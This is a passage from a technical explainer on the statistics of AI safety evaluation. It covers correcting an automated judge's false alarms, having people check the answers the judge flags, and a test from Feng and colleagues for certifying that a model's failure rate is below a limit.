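An evaluator could correct the scores for false alarms, but a balanced gold set gives an imprecise estimate of the false-alarm rate. In a set of 200 answers, half of them good, a judge with a 2% false-alarm rate makes about two false alarms. The exact 95% interval for two in 100 runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. If the false-alarm rate were 0.2%, the first model's observed failure rate of 2.88% would mean a true failure rate of 2.9%. If the false-alarm rate were 2.88% or higher, false alarms alone could explain every flag. The evaluator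 would need about 3,900 labelled good answers to estimate one model's false-alarm rate to within 0.44 points, the amount that erased the gap between the two models.

Having people label every answer that the judge flags takes much less work. In the example, they label 346 answers for the first model and 293 for the second, and confirm 108 and 54 failures. When counts are small relative to the number of prompts, the standard error of their difference is about the square root of their sum, which is 13 for the confirmed counts. These counts differ by 54, or more than four standard errors. The judge's counts differ by almost as much, 53, but the standard error is 25, so the evidence is much weaker.

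Labelling only the flagged answers leaves out the failures that the judge missed. If the judge misses more of one model's failures than the other's, the confirmed counts will favour that model. The evaluator therefore also needs to label a random sample of unflagged answers from each model.

Suppose people label 1,000 of the first model's 11,654 unflagged answers and find one failure. The unflagged answers then contain an estimated 12 failures, which brings the total to 120, or 1.0% of the 12,000 answers. The exact interval for one in 1,000 runs from almost zero to 0.56%, so the total lies between about 0.9% and 1.4%. If the evaluator had instead used the same 1,346 labels on a random sample, the sample would contain about 13 failures, and the interval would run from 0.5% to 1.6%.

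Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged answers. A judge like AILuminate's, which misses few failures but raises many false alarms, therefore works better in this two-step method than as the only source of a score. People remove the false alarms, which takes about 240 extra labels per model in the example.

### Certifying that failures are rare enough

Sometimes a developer only needs to show that a model's failure rate is below a limit, such as 1%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that allows for the judge's errors. The test starts by assuming that the failure rate is at or above the limit, α, and certifies the model only if the data make this implausible. It caps the probability of certifying an unsafe model, usually at 5%.

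The test uses a small gold set of human-labeled answers and a large set that only the judge has marked. Both must be random samples of the same model's answers to the same kind of prompt, so each model needs its own gold set. The human labels must be correct. The judge must flag failing answers more often than good ones, and its error rates must be the same in both sets.

The first step is to calculate the observed rate of a model that fails exactly at the limit:

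α′ = (1 − q1) + J × α.

With the judge from the example and a limit of 1%, α′ is 2.88%. Because sampling error could push an unsafe model's score below this value, Feng and colleagues subtract a safety margin. They certify a model if its observed failure rate is below

α′ − 1.645 × √( α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + (1 − α)² × q1(1 − q1)/m1 ),

where n, m0 and m1 count the test items and the failing and passing gold answers, as in the variance of the corrected pass rate. The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk on one side. A smaller gold set gives a wider margin, which makes certification harder.

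The theorem in Feng and colleagues' paper limits false certifications to 5% plus an error that shrinks as the number of test items and both kinds of gold answers grow. This is weaker than the 5% guarantee for finite samples that they describe. They acknowledge that the normal approximation behind the test may be inaccurate for rare failures or very small gold sets, and suggest exact intervals as a remedy. They also warn against choosing a judge with the same gold labels that later measure its error rates, because this makes the judge look better than it is. The warning is relevant to AILuminate, which uses its human ratings both to assess the judge and to improve it.

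In simulations with a limit of 25%, 100 gold labels and 10,000 judged answers, the test controlled the rate of false certifications. Feng and colleagues then tried it on two sets of toxic and hateful comments, where a Llama model with 8 billion parameters judged the work of smaller classifiers. They also tried it on SafeRLHF, where Llama judges marked a chatbot's answers. With good judges, the test certified acceptable models more often than human labels alone did. Prediction-powered inference usually did better than the test, especially with poor judges. Feng and colleagues defend their test by arguing that it shows how the judge's error rates affect the result, which helps an evaluator choose a judge.

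None of these methods performed nearly as well as a version of the test that was given the judge's error rates in advance. When Feng and colleagues limited the estimated rates to a plausible range, the test improved, most of all with fewer than 50 gold labels.

With unlimited judged answers and randomly drawn gold labels, the test beats human labels alone only if

J² > [ α² × q0(1 − q0)/f + (1 − α)² × q1(1 − q1)/(1 − f) ] / ( f(1 − f) ).

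For the judge in the example, J² is 0.77. If the limit is 25% and the model truly fails 15% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.40, so the judge helps. If the limit is 1% and the model truly fails 0.5% of the time, the right-hand side is 4.2, so the judge is not worth using in this test unless its false-alarm rate falls from 2% to about 0.2%.

If this judge is used anyway, with 12,000 judged answers and a gold set of 1,000 passing and 100 failing answers, the threshold for certification is an observed failure rate of 2.1%. The model that actually fails 0.5% of the time has an average observed rate of 2.44%, so it would be certified only about one time in four. If people instead labelled a random sample of 1,100 of its answers and certified it when five or fewer were failures, it would pass about 53% of the time, with the risk of a false certificate below 5%. Even with this method, two models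 that both fail 0.5% of the time would get different results in about half of all trials, so a certificate for only one of them is no evidence that it is safer.
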